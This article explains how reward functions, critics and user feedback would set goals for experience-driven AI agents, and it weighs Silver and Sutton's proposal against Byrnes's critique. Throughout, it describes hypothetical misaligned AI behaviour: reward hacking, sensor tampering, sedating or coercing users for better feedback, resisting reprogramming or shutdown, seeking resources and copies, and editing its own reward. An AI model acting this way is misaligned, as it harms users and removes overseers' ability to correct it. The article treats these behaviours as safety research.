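# How experience-driven and objective-driven AI agents would be given safe goals

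## What changes when an agent does not start from human behaviour

Experience-driven and objective-driven agents are two proposed kinds of AI agent that would not get their behaviour from imitating people. An experience-driven agent learns mainly by acting and observing the results. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) makes the main case for this approach. It was written by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two veterans of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. An objective-driven agent searches, at the time of acting, for the plan it predicts will best meet its objectives. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who sketched the design in 2022 while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. The builders of either kind of agent have to give it a goal and find a way to keep its pursuit of that goal within safe limits.

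Developers first train the language models behind today's chatbots and software agents to predict text that people wrote. By the time anyone gives such a model a goal, it already tends to answer a question or carry out a request roughly as a person would. That tendency is the human-imitation prior ("prior" meaning what a system starts from before new evidence comes in). It prevents a good deal of unsafe behaviour without anyone having to specify what to avoid.

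### How an agent gets a goal

A robot that cleans an office at night has, at each moment, some sensor readings and a choice of actions: drive forward, turn, switch on the brush, or go back to the charger. The rule that picks an action from the readings is the robot's *policy*. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a *reward function*, a rule that turns what happened into a number, instead of writing the policy by hand. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the total of that number. For example, the robot might earn one point for each gram of dust that reaches its bin. Engineers with a background in control theory tend to write a *cost* instead, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so training reduces it.

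Reward measures what has already happened, so it does not help much in deciding what to do next. Suppose the robot is at a door with two grams of dust in front of it and nine grams in a meeting room down the corridor, and has enough battery to clean up only one of the two. Driving down the corridor brings no reward for a minute. To choose well, the robot needs a *critic*, or value function, which learns to predict how much reward will follow from a situation. After enough nights, the critic predicts about nine for heading down the corridor to the meeting room and about two for brushing by the door, so the robot sets off down the corridor.

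A *world model* is also a learned predictor, but it predicts events. For example, it might predict that if the robot turns left, a chair leg will be in its way in four seconds. The robot can use the model to simulate several plans and score the predicted results with its cost function or its critic before it moves.

The reward function and the critic are easy to confuse, but much of the later argument depends on the difference between them. In the simple case, a person writes the reward function, while training produces the critic from the situations the agent happened to encounter. The agent usually judges a plan by the critic's estimate. *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2026) therefore distinguishes two possible failures. The reward function may not match what the designer intended, or the critic may not match the reward function.

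### What imitation supplies

A language model also has a policy, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text. Pretraining sets those probabilities by imitation. Developers then train the model towards a goal. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, that goal comes from people's choices between sample replies. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and developers train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores higher.

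Training a model only to maximise a reward produces bad results. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue stories cheerfully, using a classifier of product reviews to supply the reward. Without any further constraint, the model wrote text that the classifier scored highly, such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". A better reward would not fully solve this problem. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a model that maximises reward alone ends up putting all its probability on the single best-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

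The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Training then maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

or in words: expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the pretrained model. Here x is a piece of text, π_θ is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the pretrained one. The *expected reward* is the average score of the texts that the model now writes. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the model has moved. Take the texts it now writes, work out how many times more probable each has become than it was under π₀, take the logarithm, and average. The result is zero if nothing has changed and large if the model often writes what the pretrained model would hardly ever have written. *Beta* is an exchange rate. It fixes how much extra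 reward can justify a given amount of drift.

Korbak and colleagues show that this objective has an exact best solution:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The best policy under the penalty takes the pretrained model's probability for each text, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the pretrained model would give an ordinary reply 99.9% of the time and a bizarre one 0.1% of the time, and a flawed reward model scores the ordinary reply at 1 and the bizarre one at 5. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the bizarre reply. With the penalty, it gives the bizarre reply about 0.7% of the time when beta, the penalty's strength, is 2, about 5% when beta is 1, and about 75% when beta is 0.5.

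The pretrained model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so text that people rarely write starts with a tiny probability and needs more reward than other text to become common. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from this principle, and notes that the KL divergence suits it better than other measures of distance because it heavily penalises making a very unlikely action likely. But the penalty is logarithmic. If one text is a thousand times rarer than another, extra reward of about 6.9 times beta, the weight on the KL penalty, is enough to make the two equally common, and this is a small amount when beta is small.

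Ziegler and colleagues had several reasons for using the KL penalty. One was to keep the model in the range of texts where the reward model's scores were still meaningful. The penalty was also part of the task, because the human judges looked only at style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reward did not specify coherence, which came from the pretrained model.

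Staying close to natural language does not keep a model decent, as the same team found by accident. A coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model sought the lowest human ratings while still staying close to natural language. The judges had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low. Training ran while the researchers slept, and by the end the model produced only sexually explicit text, in fluent English, whatever the opening line.

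Even when implemented correctly, the penalty does not reliably stop an agent from exploiting a bad reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, still teaches it as a guard against models that exploit errors in the reward model. But in an experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small Llama model trained on another model's scores learned to exploit that judge at every penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1, much as it did with no penalty. A stronger judge exposed the problem each time. Cohen and colleagues also raise a theoretical concern that a capable optimiser can exploit the gaps in a pretrained model's approximation of people. In an unfamiliar situation, the model has to leave some probability on actions that no person would take, because it lacks the data to rule them out, and the optimiser can build on those actions.

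Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published recipe for training reasoning models, leaves it out on the ground that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. The reward in that recipe is a rule that checks the final answer. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains what goes missing. If reward is simply one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, a model that repeats a single correct answer for ever scores as well as a model that keeps the full human variety of correct answers. Reward alone cannot choose between them. A small KL penalty can, at least in principle: it favours the pretrained model with its wrong answers filtered out and everything else left as it was. (In practice, Dymetman argues, lowering beta tends to push real models towards a handful of answers instead.)

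Imitation's contribution is probably clearest when several behaviours would earn the same reward, because the pretrained model then determines which one the agent chooses. The reward determines only a few aspects of the agent's behaviour and leaves the rest to the pretrained model.

### What is missing without it

The cleaning robot described earlier has learned only from cleaning up dust. It has either no π₀ or a useless one, such as the random behaviour of an untrained network, and staying close to random behaviour would not protect anyone. The objective is then just expected reward, so the reward has to specify everything the designer wants.

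A human cleaner knows without being told not to unplug a server to reach the dust behind it, or vacuum up a contract that has fallen off a desk. A reward of one point per gram of dust includes none of this. The designer has to anticipate each such problem, find a way for the robot to detect it, and give it a weight, deciding, for example, whether unplugging a server should lose the robot fifty points or fifty thousand. Anything the designer forgets has a weight of zero, so the robot will sacrifice it to collect even a speck more dust.

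Not starting from human behaviour hardly matters in board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, and winning is more or less all that anyone wants from a chess program. Silver and Sutton say that agents of this type did not progress from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones where the rewards seem ill-defined. They also don't propose discarding human data entirely. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that trained on about a hundred thousand human-made proofs and then generated a hundred million more by itself. Such an agent starts with something learned from people, but how much of it remains after that much further training depends on whether anything in the objective holds the agent to it.

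Human behaviour is an imperfect model of safety. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a very capable imitator with ordinary human moral flaws, or an ordinary human wish to stay alive, could be a serious danger. Silver and Sutton object that imitators inherit their teachers' mistakes and cannot go much beyond what their teachers know. Byrnes is far more worried than they are about agents trained by reinforcement, but he agrees that imitation limits what language models can work out for themselves. He thinks it also makes them easier to align, and that a developer cannot keep this benefit while removing the limit. How strict the limit is remains open to argument. If he is right that the two are linked, though, the people most eager to abandon imitation would also give up what made goals easy to set.

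### Three ways a goal can go wrong

*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated reward in a way its designer did not want. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing progress. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, knocking them over repeatedly. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei observed in the post that an agent trained to imitate people would have headed for the finish, since nearly everyone who plays does. *A New Definition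 & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) builds that observation into a definition. An agent is reward hacking when it pursues a proxy for the true objective beyond the range of some reference behaviour and does worse at the true objective as a result.

*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward is exactly right. The agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. Suppose the cleaning robot trained only in offices with pale floors, where every dark patch was dirt. Its critic may have learned to assign a high value to removing dark patches, because in those offices this always put dust in the bin. In an office with a dark rug, the robot follows the critic's estimate and scrubs the rug until the battery runs out, although the reward function gives no reward for this. Bengio and colleagues note that such an agent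 behaves as intended in training and in safety tests, and departs from the intended behaviour only after deployment.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to stay running, gain resources and resist changes to their goals. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open a laptop to reprogram it. If she succeeds, a cure becomes less likely, so a plan to trick her scores better than a plan to let her carry on, even though nobody gave the AI a wish to preserve itself. The AI would also have reason to seek money, influence and extra copies of itself, because they make a cure more likely. The claim applies only to agents that have preferences about the future, especially the future weeks or more ahead, and can plan flexibly towards it. A robot that cared only about dust over the next ten seconds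 would have little reason to guard its off switch.

### The two programmes

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is valued at 5 billion dollars and aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sutton has left Keen, John Carmack's company, to start his own lab building AI that learns in real time, as Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. The agents in Silver and Sutton's joint essay would pursue a reward computed from measured signals such as heart rate or exam results, and user feedback could change that reward over time.

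The goals in LeCun's "Objective-Driven AI" (2023) come from inside the machine. Wollowski's summary, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2024), quotes LeCun's hope for machines that follow "intrinsic objectives" instead of external supervision or rewards. The design centres on a cost module. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains that part of this module is hard-wired and cannot learn, while a trainable critic predicts what the fixed part will register later.

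The experience-driven programme would let an agent's goal change with experience, while the objective-driven programme would keep the core of the goal fixed. The same questions apply to both: who writes the goal, what can change it once the agent is running, and what happens when it is wrong?

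## A reward assembled from measured signals and user feedback

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton published a proposal for a reward that users can correct. They describe it in a few paragraphs, without equations, in an essay written for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*.

### Judging results instead of actions

Language models typically get their rewards from what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement. An expert judges an action, or picks the best of several, without seeing the results. Suppose a health assistant advises a user with insomnia to spend less time in bed. A rater who disagrees gives the advice a low score, training makes the assistant less likely to suggest it, and nobody finds out whether it would have worked. According to Silver and Sutton, this usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters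 undervalue.

Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from games. AlphaZero was rewarded for winning, not for making moves people approved of, and it found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Expert players scoring each move would presumably have marked down the ones they did not yet understand. Silver and Sutton extend the point to reasoning in general. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by running experiments and looking at the results.

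Training on human judgements probably limits a model less than this suggests. People can often recognise a better proof or essay than they could have written, so a model trained on their judgements can come to write better ones than they do. But if people judge actions before seeing the results, the model can't learn the value of an action that looks wrong at first. Such actions are common in medicine, teaching and laboratory science, and most of the essay's examples come from fields like these.

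The alternative is a *grounded reward*, which is computed from measured consequences. A language tutor's reward could be based on exam results, and a reward for an agent working on global warming could be based on carbon dioxide readings. People can supply grounded rewards too. In one of the essay's examples, a user reports whether a cake was tasty. That report is grounded because the user has eaten the cake, while an expert's opinion of the recipe would be prejudgement. Feedback is therefore grounded if it comes after the consequences, but this is less clear-cut when the consequences are slow. A runner who is happy with a training plan after a week has experienced a week of it, but can only guess how it will affect their knees in ten years.

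A grounded reward can also be the wrong one. The CoastRunners score measured what the boat actually did, and the agent still went round in circles. Silver and Sutton list dozens of quantities that could serve as rewards, including error rates, hunger, profit, likes, income and power. Most people would hesitate to let a very capable agent maximise some of these without limit.

### One number or several

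The idea that a single number could drive an intelligent agent is older than the essay. Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one reward signal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) went further, proposing that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment. Even a simple goal would require many skills in a complicated world. To do really well, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to see, handle crockery, plan its evening and understand a person who tells it that guests are coming at six.

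This reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns how an agent becomes capable, so it could be true even of a robot that throws out the crockery to keep the kitchen clean. A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, disputes the hypothesis and links the question to safe and ethical AI. A scalar reward is a single number. The alternative is a vector reward, which keeps a separate number for each objective. A single total can hide a bad result on one objective behind a good result on another. With separate numbers, a designer could require a minimum for each objective.

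Silver and Sutton concede in the later essay that optimizing a single measured signal does not seem like a way to build a general-purpose AI that users can steer. They still use a single number as the reward, but a learned function computes it.

### A network that chooses the signals

The reward function in their proposal could be a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number, the reward. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. If the user asked for help learning Spanish, it could return their exam results instead. The agent would then train on that reward.

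Unlike a chatbot's reward model, the proposed network would base its score on what happened after the agent acted. While the agent was learning, users could give feedback, such as how satisfied they were, and this would keep adjusting the network so that it chose and combined the signals better.

Such a network would need to know that a request like "improve my fitness" relates to heart rate and sleep, and not to, say, the price of running shoes. How it would learn this is an open question. The easiest way would be to start from a language model. Some of the prior learned from imitating humans would then return to the system through the reward function, even if the policy itself had never imitated anyone. Silver and Sutton do not discuss this option, but their proposal does not exclude it.

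### The two loops

Silver and Sutton describe the scheme as *bi-level optimisation*, which means one optimisation nested inside another. The inner loop trains the agent on the current reward function. In symbols, it looks for the policy

$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_\phi(e_t, u_t)\Big]$$

Here e_t is the measurements from the environment at time t, such as today's step count, and u_t is the interaction between the agent and the user. The reward network r_φ turns these into a number, and φ (phi) is the set of its adjustable settings. Gamma is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The goal is to find the behavior that earns the most reward in the long run while the reward function is held fixed.

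The outer loop adjusts the reward function itself:

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}\Big[\sum_t f_t\Big]$$

where f_t is the user's feedback at time t. For each possible reward function, imagine the agent that would result from training on it, and ask how satisfied the user would be with that agent. The best reward function is the one whose agent gets the best feedback. The inner loop can learn from measurements that arrive all day, while the outer loop needs only an occasional word from the user. This is why Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning.

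The scheme is less complete than these formulas make it look. The essay does not specify what f_t is beyond the example of a satisfaction level, how often the user gives it, or whether the outer loop should aim for satisfaction this week or over a lifetime. Nor does it specify the network's initial settings or the rule for changing them. Designing that rule is a hard technical problem, because comparing two reward functions exactly would mean fully training an agent on each, which is impractical after every complaint. A working system would have to change φ a little at a time while the agent kept learning, so neither loop would ever finish.

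When φ changes, the critic also still has the predictions it learned under the old reward function, so for a while the agent might go on valuing situations that no longer bring much reward. A world model would help. If the agent can predict tomorrow's steps and sleep, it can score those predictions again with the new reward function and choose a different plan at once. Silver and Sutton want their agents to have a world model. In their example, a health assistant considers recommending a local gym or a health podcast, and predicts how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user would say next.

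The essay also leaves open whose feedback counts. An assistant that wakes its user at 5 a.m. for a run may please the user but annoy the rest of the household. Neither loop includes anything like a chatbot's KL penalty, or a fixed limit that applies whatever the user says, though a developer could add either one.

According to a footnote in the essay, human feedback, provided it is grounded, can also be seen as the agent's one overall objective. The agent pursues it by constructing a reward function from the measured signals and maximising that. (The footnote calls this an "intrinsic" reward function, a term from earlier work on curiosity and self-motivated learning.) The mathematics hardly changes, since the sum of the f_t was already the top-level objective, but the two descriptions suggest different designs. In the first, an agent pursues heart rate and sleep while a separate process,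 perhaps under a developer's control, adjusts its reward from outside. In the second, the agent as a whole pursues good feedback, and the user's heart rate is only a means to it. Any way of getting good feedback would then serve the agent's objective, including ways that have nothing to do with fitness. Much of the dispute between Byrnes and the scheme's defenders is about whether user feedback can be relied on in this role.

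### One round of correction

A small made-up example shows how a correction would work. Suppose the reward network for a fitness assistant has learned to do nothing more complicated than weigh three signals:

$$r = w_1\,\frac{\text{steps}}{10{,}000} + w_2\,\frac{\text{hours of sleep}}{8} + w_3\,\frac{\text{fall in resting heart rate}}{10}$$

The weights start at 0.4 for steps, 0.4 for sleep and 0.2 for heart rate. The assistant uses its world model to predict how two plans, one pushy and one moderate, would affect the user. The pushy plan has the user walking late into the evening. Its weighted scores are 0.56 for steps, 0.30 for sleep and 0.06 for heart rate, for a total of 0.92. The moderate plan totals 0.71, so the assistant chooses the pushy one.

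After a few days of this, the user complains of being exhausted. In response, the outer loop changes the weights to 0.1 for steps, 0.7 for sleep and 0.2 for heart rate, and the assistant scores the plans again.

| Plan | Steps a day | Hours of sleep | Fall in resting heart rate (beats a minute) | Score before the complaint | Score after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy | 14,000 | 6 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.725 |
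| Moderate | 8,000 | 7 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.7325 |

The moderate plan now scores higher, so the assistant changes its advice. Nobody had to write a rule against exhausting people, and the user did not need to know that the weights existed. Silver and Sutton hope for this behaviour.

But the moderate plan wins by only 0.0075, even after a large change to the weights. If the heart-rate weight stays at 0.2 and the three weights still add up to one, the weight on steps has to fall from 0.4 to about 0.11 before the moderate plan scores highest. A correction halfway to the new weights would leave the pushy plan ahead, 0.82 to 0.72. The user would complain, get the same advice, and might reasonably conclude that complaining was useless. Gradual changes to a reward don't always produce gradual changes in behaviour, because an agent that always takes the best-scoring plan keeps the same plan until another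 scores higher.

The problem here comes partly from the shape of the formula. The reward for steps keeps growing beyond 10,000, so 14,000 steps count as 1.4 and make up for a short night. If the reward stopped growing at 10,000, the weight on steps would only have to fall below about 0.25. A neural network could learn a limit like that, but "I'm exhausted" doesn't indicate whether to change the weights, add the limit or do something else. A satisfaction score of two out of five is even less informative. If the user's real complaint is a sore knee, no choice of these three weights will represent it. The network would need the user's reports of pain as another input, which the proposal allows.

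### Safety benefits and admissions

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some safety risks, but argue that it may also bring three benefits. The first is that an experiential agent can observe its surroundings and adapt when hardware fails or a pandemic changes how people live, whereas a fixed system may carry on as before. The agent could also notice that its behaviour is causing people concern or distress, and change that behaviour.

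An agent that notices distress will avoid it only if distress lowers its reward, so this benefit depends on getting the reward right. The fitness assistant's world model might predict the user's exhaustion accurately, but under the first set of weights the prediction would not change the assistant's choice, because exhaustion enters the formula only through lost sleep. Adaptability can also be unwelcome. Silver and Sutton mention an agent learning to get round malfunctioning hardware, and such an agent might also learn to get round a deliberate restriction.

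The second benefit is that users can correct a bad reward function step by step. Silver and Sutton use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that maximises paperclip production. They suggest that in an experience-driven system, signs of human concern could change the reward before the paperclips used up all of the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system. As with human goals, they add, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

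The comparison with human goal-setting is fair for ordinary mistakes. A manager who pays a sales team by the number of calls soon notices that the calls are very short, and changes the bonus. This works because the damage shows early, the manager can recover from a bad month, and the sales team can't stop the change. The fitness example meets the same three conditions. An agent whose mistakes are hidden or irreversible doesn't meet the first two, and Byrnes doubts that a very capable agent would meet the third. Step-by-step correction is therefore most convincing for modest agents with quick, visible effects, and less so for the essay's more ambitious examples, such as an agent that works for years on reducing carbon dioxide.

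The last of the three benefits is that physical experience takes time, which may limit how fast AI could improve itself. Even if an AI designs a new drug, the real-world trials can't be finished overnight. This limit applies only where learning has to wait for the physical world. It does not slow an agent that learns from running code or proving theorems, and Silver and Sutton themselves propose a reward based on measurements from a materials simulator. Lessons that took one agent a long time to learn can also spread quickly. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, Sutton predicts that people will copy a trained agent and let the copy go on learning.

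The essay briefly admits two serious risks. An agent that acts by itself for long periods in pursuit of distant goals gives people fewer chances to step in, and Silver and Sutton say that this calls for "a high bar of trust and responsibility". Moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may also make AI systems harder to interpret. This second risk follows from a change they want, since they think it highly unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought and expect agents to discover more efficient ones. Both risks count against the second benefit in particular, because correcting a reward depends on somebody noticing a problem while there is still time to change it.

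### How complete the break with human data is

The agents in the essay do not start from nothing. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which began with a hundred thousand human proofs. These were only about a tenth of one per cent of the eventual total, but they had more influence than that share suggests because they determined where the search began. AlphaProof also had a formal proving system, which a health assistant would lack, to check its steps, so any proof that passed was valid.

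Silver and Sutton say in another footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that people are part of that experience. The same is true of an agent that mostly talks to users, so the break with human data is a matter of degree.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

The two men's new companies sit at different points on that scale. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, in London, is building what he calls a superlearner. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the superlearner as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to scientific breakthroughs, without pre-training or human data. They are partners at Sequoia Capital, which co-led the company's first funding round, so this is an investor's account, though an unusually specific one.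 They also name the Era of Experience as the company's guiding idea.

If Ineffable keeps to this description, its system will have no human-imitation prior. That creates a problem for the reward scheme in Silver's own essay, where a user states a goal in ordinary words, because a system with no human data could not interpret those words. Huang and Lin suggest that a superlearner could rediscover language, but inventing a language would not enable it to work out what an English speaker means by "fitness". Somebody would have to teach it English, or attach a reward network that had learned from people.

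The company has the means to try. It raised 1.1 billion dollars in April 2026, which Kahn calls the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Junhyuk Oh, who led reinforcement learning for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, will run the company's reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing hardware. The British government has also invested, through its fund Sovereign AI. The fund's announcement (Sovereign AI, 2026) offers start-ups such as Ineffable access to the country's largest AI supercomputers and help with visas, but mentions no safety conditions.

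Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. The lab works on agents that never stop learning. Today's language models do nearly all their learning before release, and their weights, the numbers that store what they have learned, then stay fixed. Oak Lab's founders start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complicated than any agent that no amount of advance training can cover it. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the company says its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and its long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts.

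Oak Lab's founders are less strict about human data than Ineffable's investors. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed accepts any amount of pre-training as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Javed also wants each user to be able to teach their own copy, which would make user feedback far more personal than it is now but safety testing harder. A developer can learn something about a model with fixed weights by testing it before release, but would learn much less from those tests about thousands of copies that have each spent a year learning from a different person.

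Learning without stored data could also make rewards harder to correct. A developer with a record of past experience can rescore it after changing the reward function and retrain the critic on the result. An agent that keeps no such record would have to relearn the critic's predictions from new experience, unless it could avoid this by planning with a world model. Sutton intends his agents to plan. In *The Oak Architecture*, a 2025 NeurIPS talk, he outlines a design in which an agent builds new features of its world, sets itself a subtask based on each, learns to carry out the subtask, learns a model of the results, and plans with that model. The agent would therefore create many of its own smaller goals, but somebody else would still have to supply the overall reward those goals serve.

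Neither company appears to have published a detailed account of how it would choose that overall reward or keep an agent's goals safe. For Ineffable, the closest is still the 2025 essay. Oak Lab's founders talk mostly about learning and efficiency. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports Sutton's complaint that generative AI cannot evaluate its own output. An agent that could do so would need some standard to evaluate by. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says he wants a mind that keeps its knowledge coherent as it learns instead of "drifting off into crazy land", but this concerns the agent's beliefs rather than its goals. Asked whether people will become irrelevant if all goes well, he says he does not think so at all, and that the world will become more interesting for them. When the founders say they want to be "super aligned",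 they are referring to the staff.

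## The dispute over whether user feedback can correct a bad reward

Steven Byrnes works full-time on giving safe goals to the kind of agent that Silver and Sutton describe, and he replied to their essay the month it appeared. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he agrees with much of the essay. He too expects the most powerful AI to come from reinforcement learning, and he thinks it will probably need long-term goals. But he doesn't believe user feedback could steer such an agent. He expects the scheme to produce something like a human sociopath, an AI that cooperates as long as doing so benefits it and doesn't care whether its users live or die.

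Byrnes leaves aside cases where people are confused about what they want. His test is one that hardly anyone would dispute: an AI that is waiting for a good opportunity to murder its programmers is misaligned. He says that nobody, himself included, has a plan that gives strong reason to expect anything better from a powerful agent of this type. (He had already made the same complaint about LeCun's design.)

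### Gaming the fitness assistant

Readings for steps, sleep and heart rate can all improve without the user getting any fitter. Byrnes suggests that an agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to make them sleep longer. It could also force the user to exercise all day by threatening to kill them, and stop them from switching the agent off. An agent with five years to raise a user's Spanish exam results might steal money to pay for tutors, or bribe the examiner.

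The made-up fitness assistant shows how a developer might try to keep up with such tricks. After the user complained of exhaustion, the weights became 0.1 for steps, 0.7 for sleep and 0.2 for heart rate, and the moderate plan scored 0.7325. Now suppose the assistant puts the tracker on a machine that shakes it 40,000 times a day. The user sleeps seven hours as before, and their heart rate doesn't change. The score is

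$$0.1 \times 4 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{7}{8} + 0.2 \times 0 = 1.0125$$

so the trick easily beats the honest plan. The developer responds by ignoring steps beyond 10,000. That cuts the trick's score to 0.7125, and the honest plan is ahead again. The patch has worked. But if the assistant also sedates the user, and the formula counts up to eight hours of sleep, the two tricks together score 0.80.

| Plan | Steps recorded | Hours of sleep recorded | Fall in resting heart rate | Score with no cap on steps | Score with steps capped at 10,000 |
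|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8,000 | 7 | 2 | 0.7325 | 0.7325 |
| Shaking machine | 40,000 | 7 | 0 | 1.0125 | 0.7125 |
| Shaking machine and sedative | 40,000 | 8 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

A patch that removes one trick can therefore leave another that still scores higher than the honest plan. The honest plan scores lower partly because exercise is hard. A user who really walked 10,000 steps and slept for eight hours would also score 0.80, and any fall in heart rate would raise their score above the trick's. Most users won't manage that every day, while the machine and the sedative work every time.

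The arithmetic holds only if the assistant can find these tricks and carry them out. An app that only sends messages can't move a tracker or put anything in a drink. It also holds only if the outer loop, which adjusts the reward in response to feedback, doesn't detect the tricks. A user would presumably report finding their tracker on a paint shaker or waking up groggy every morning.

Silver's defence relies on complaints of this kind. On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, he returned to the paperclip example, this time with a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being. Once people showed distress at the paperclips, the system would switch to a different combination of measured signals. Silver said he did not claim to have the answers and that getting this right would take an enormous amount of research, but he thought some version could turn out to be more adaptive than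 today's systems and therefore safer.

User feedback is a reasonable answer to mistakes that people can see and object to. But Byrnes points out that satisfaction and distress are measured signals too. An agent could get better feedback by forcing the user to give it, or by changing the user so that they show less distress. In the fitness example, a strong enough sedative would raise the sleep score and reduce complaints.

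One commenter on Byrnes's essay thought it unrealistic that an agent would learn to force people to praise it. Early in training, the agent would be too weak to succeed, so its clumsy attempts would earn bad feedback and its critic would learn to rate coercion as a bad idea. Byrnes replied that AlphaZero must have learned early in its chess training that losing the queen is bad, yet it still discovered when to sacrifice one. He argues that an agent good enough to run companies or do original science would explore too widely to be stuck with its first lessons.

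Another of Byrnes's examples gives the commenter's hope some support. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, although their brain's reward system would respond to it strongly. They judge the plan by what they value now, as the critic does in an agent, and since they never take the drug, their judgement never changes. An agent might avoid sedating its user in the same way. But this protection is fragile in an agent that learns all the time, because sedating the user successfully even once would make the critic rate that plan higher. Byrnes also notes that some people take a medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant, or one that blocks the effects of opioids, which amounts to editing their own reward function. That is admirable in a person, but a programmer would not want an agent to edit its own reward function.

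### What the outer loop has to choose from

Byrnes accepts that the two-loop scheme is more sophisticated than a fixed formula. He pictures it as two buttons, marked "good" and "bad", connected to a small learning system inside the reward function. That system uses the button presses to set weights on perhaps a hundred measurements, such as the user's body mass index, a company's profits or Facebook likes. He calls the result "a 100-dimensional snake pit". A better way of choosing the weights doesn't help if every possible choice rewards dangerous behaviour.

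The fitness formula has only three dimensions, which makes the claim easy to check. Suppose the assistant adds a third trick, a pill that slows the user's resting heart rate by ten beats a minute. The faked plan now gets full marks on every signal, so for any weights that add up to one,

$$w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1 \;>\; 0.8\,w_1 + 0.875\,w_2 + 0.2\,w_3$$

where the right-hand side is the score of the honest plan. That score can never exceed 0.875, which it reaches only if all the weight is on sleep. The user could give perfectly sincere feedback every hour, and the outer loop would still have no setting of these weights that puts honesty first.

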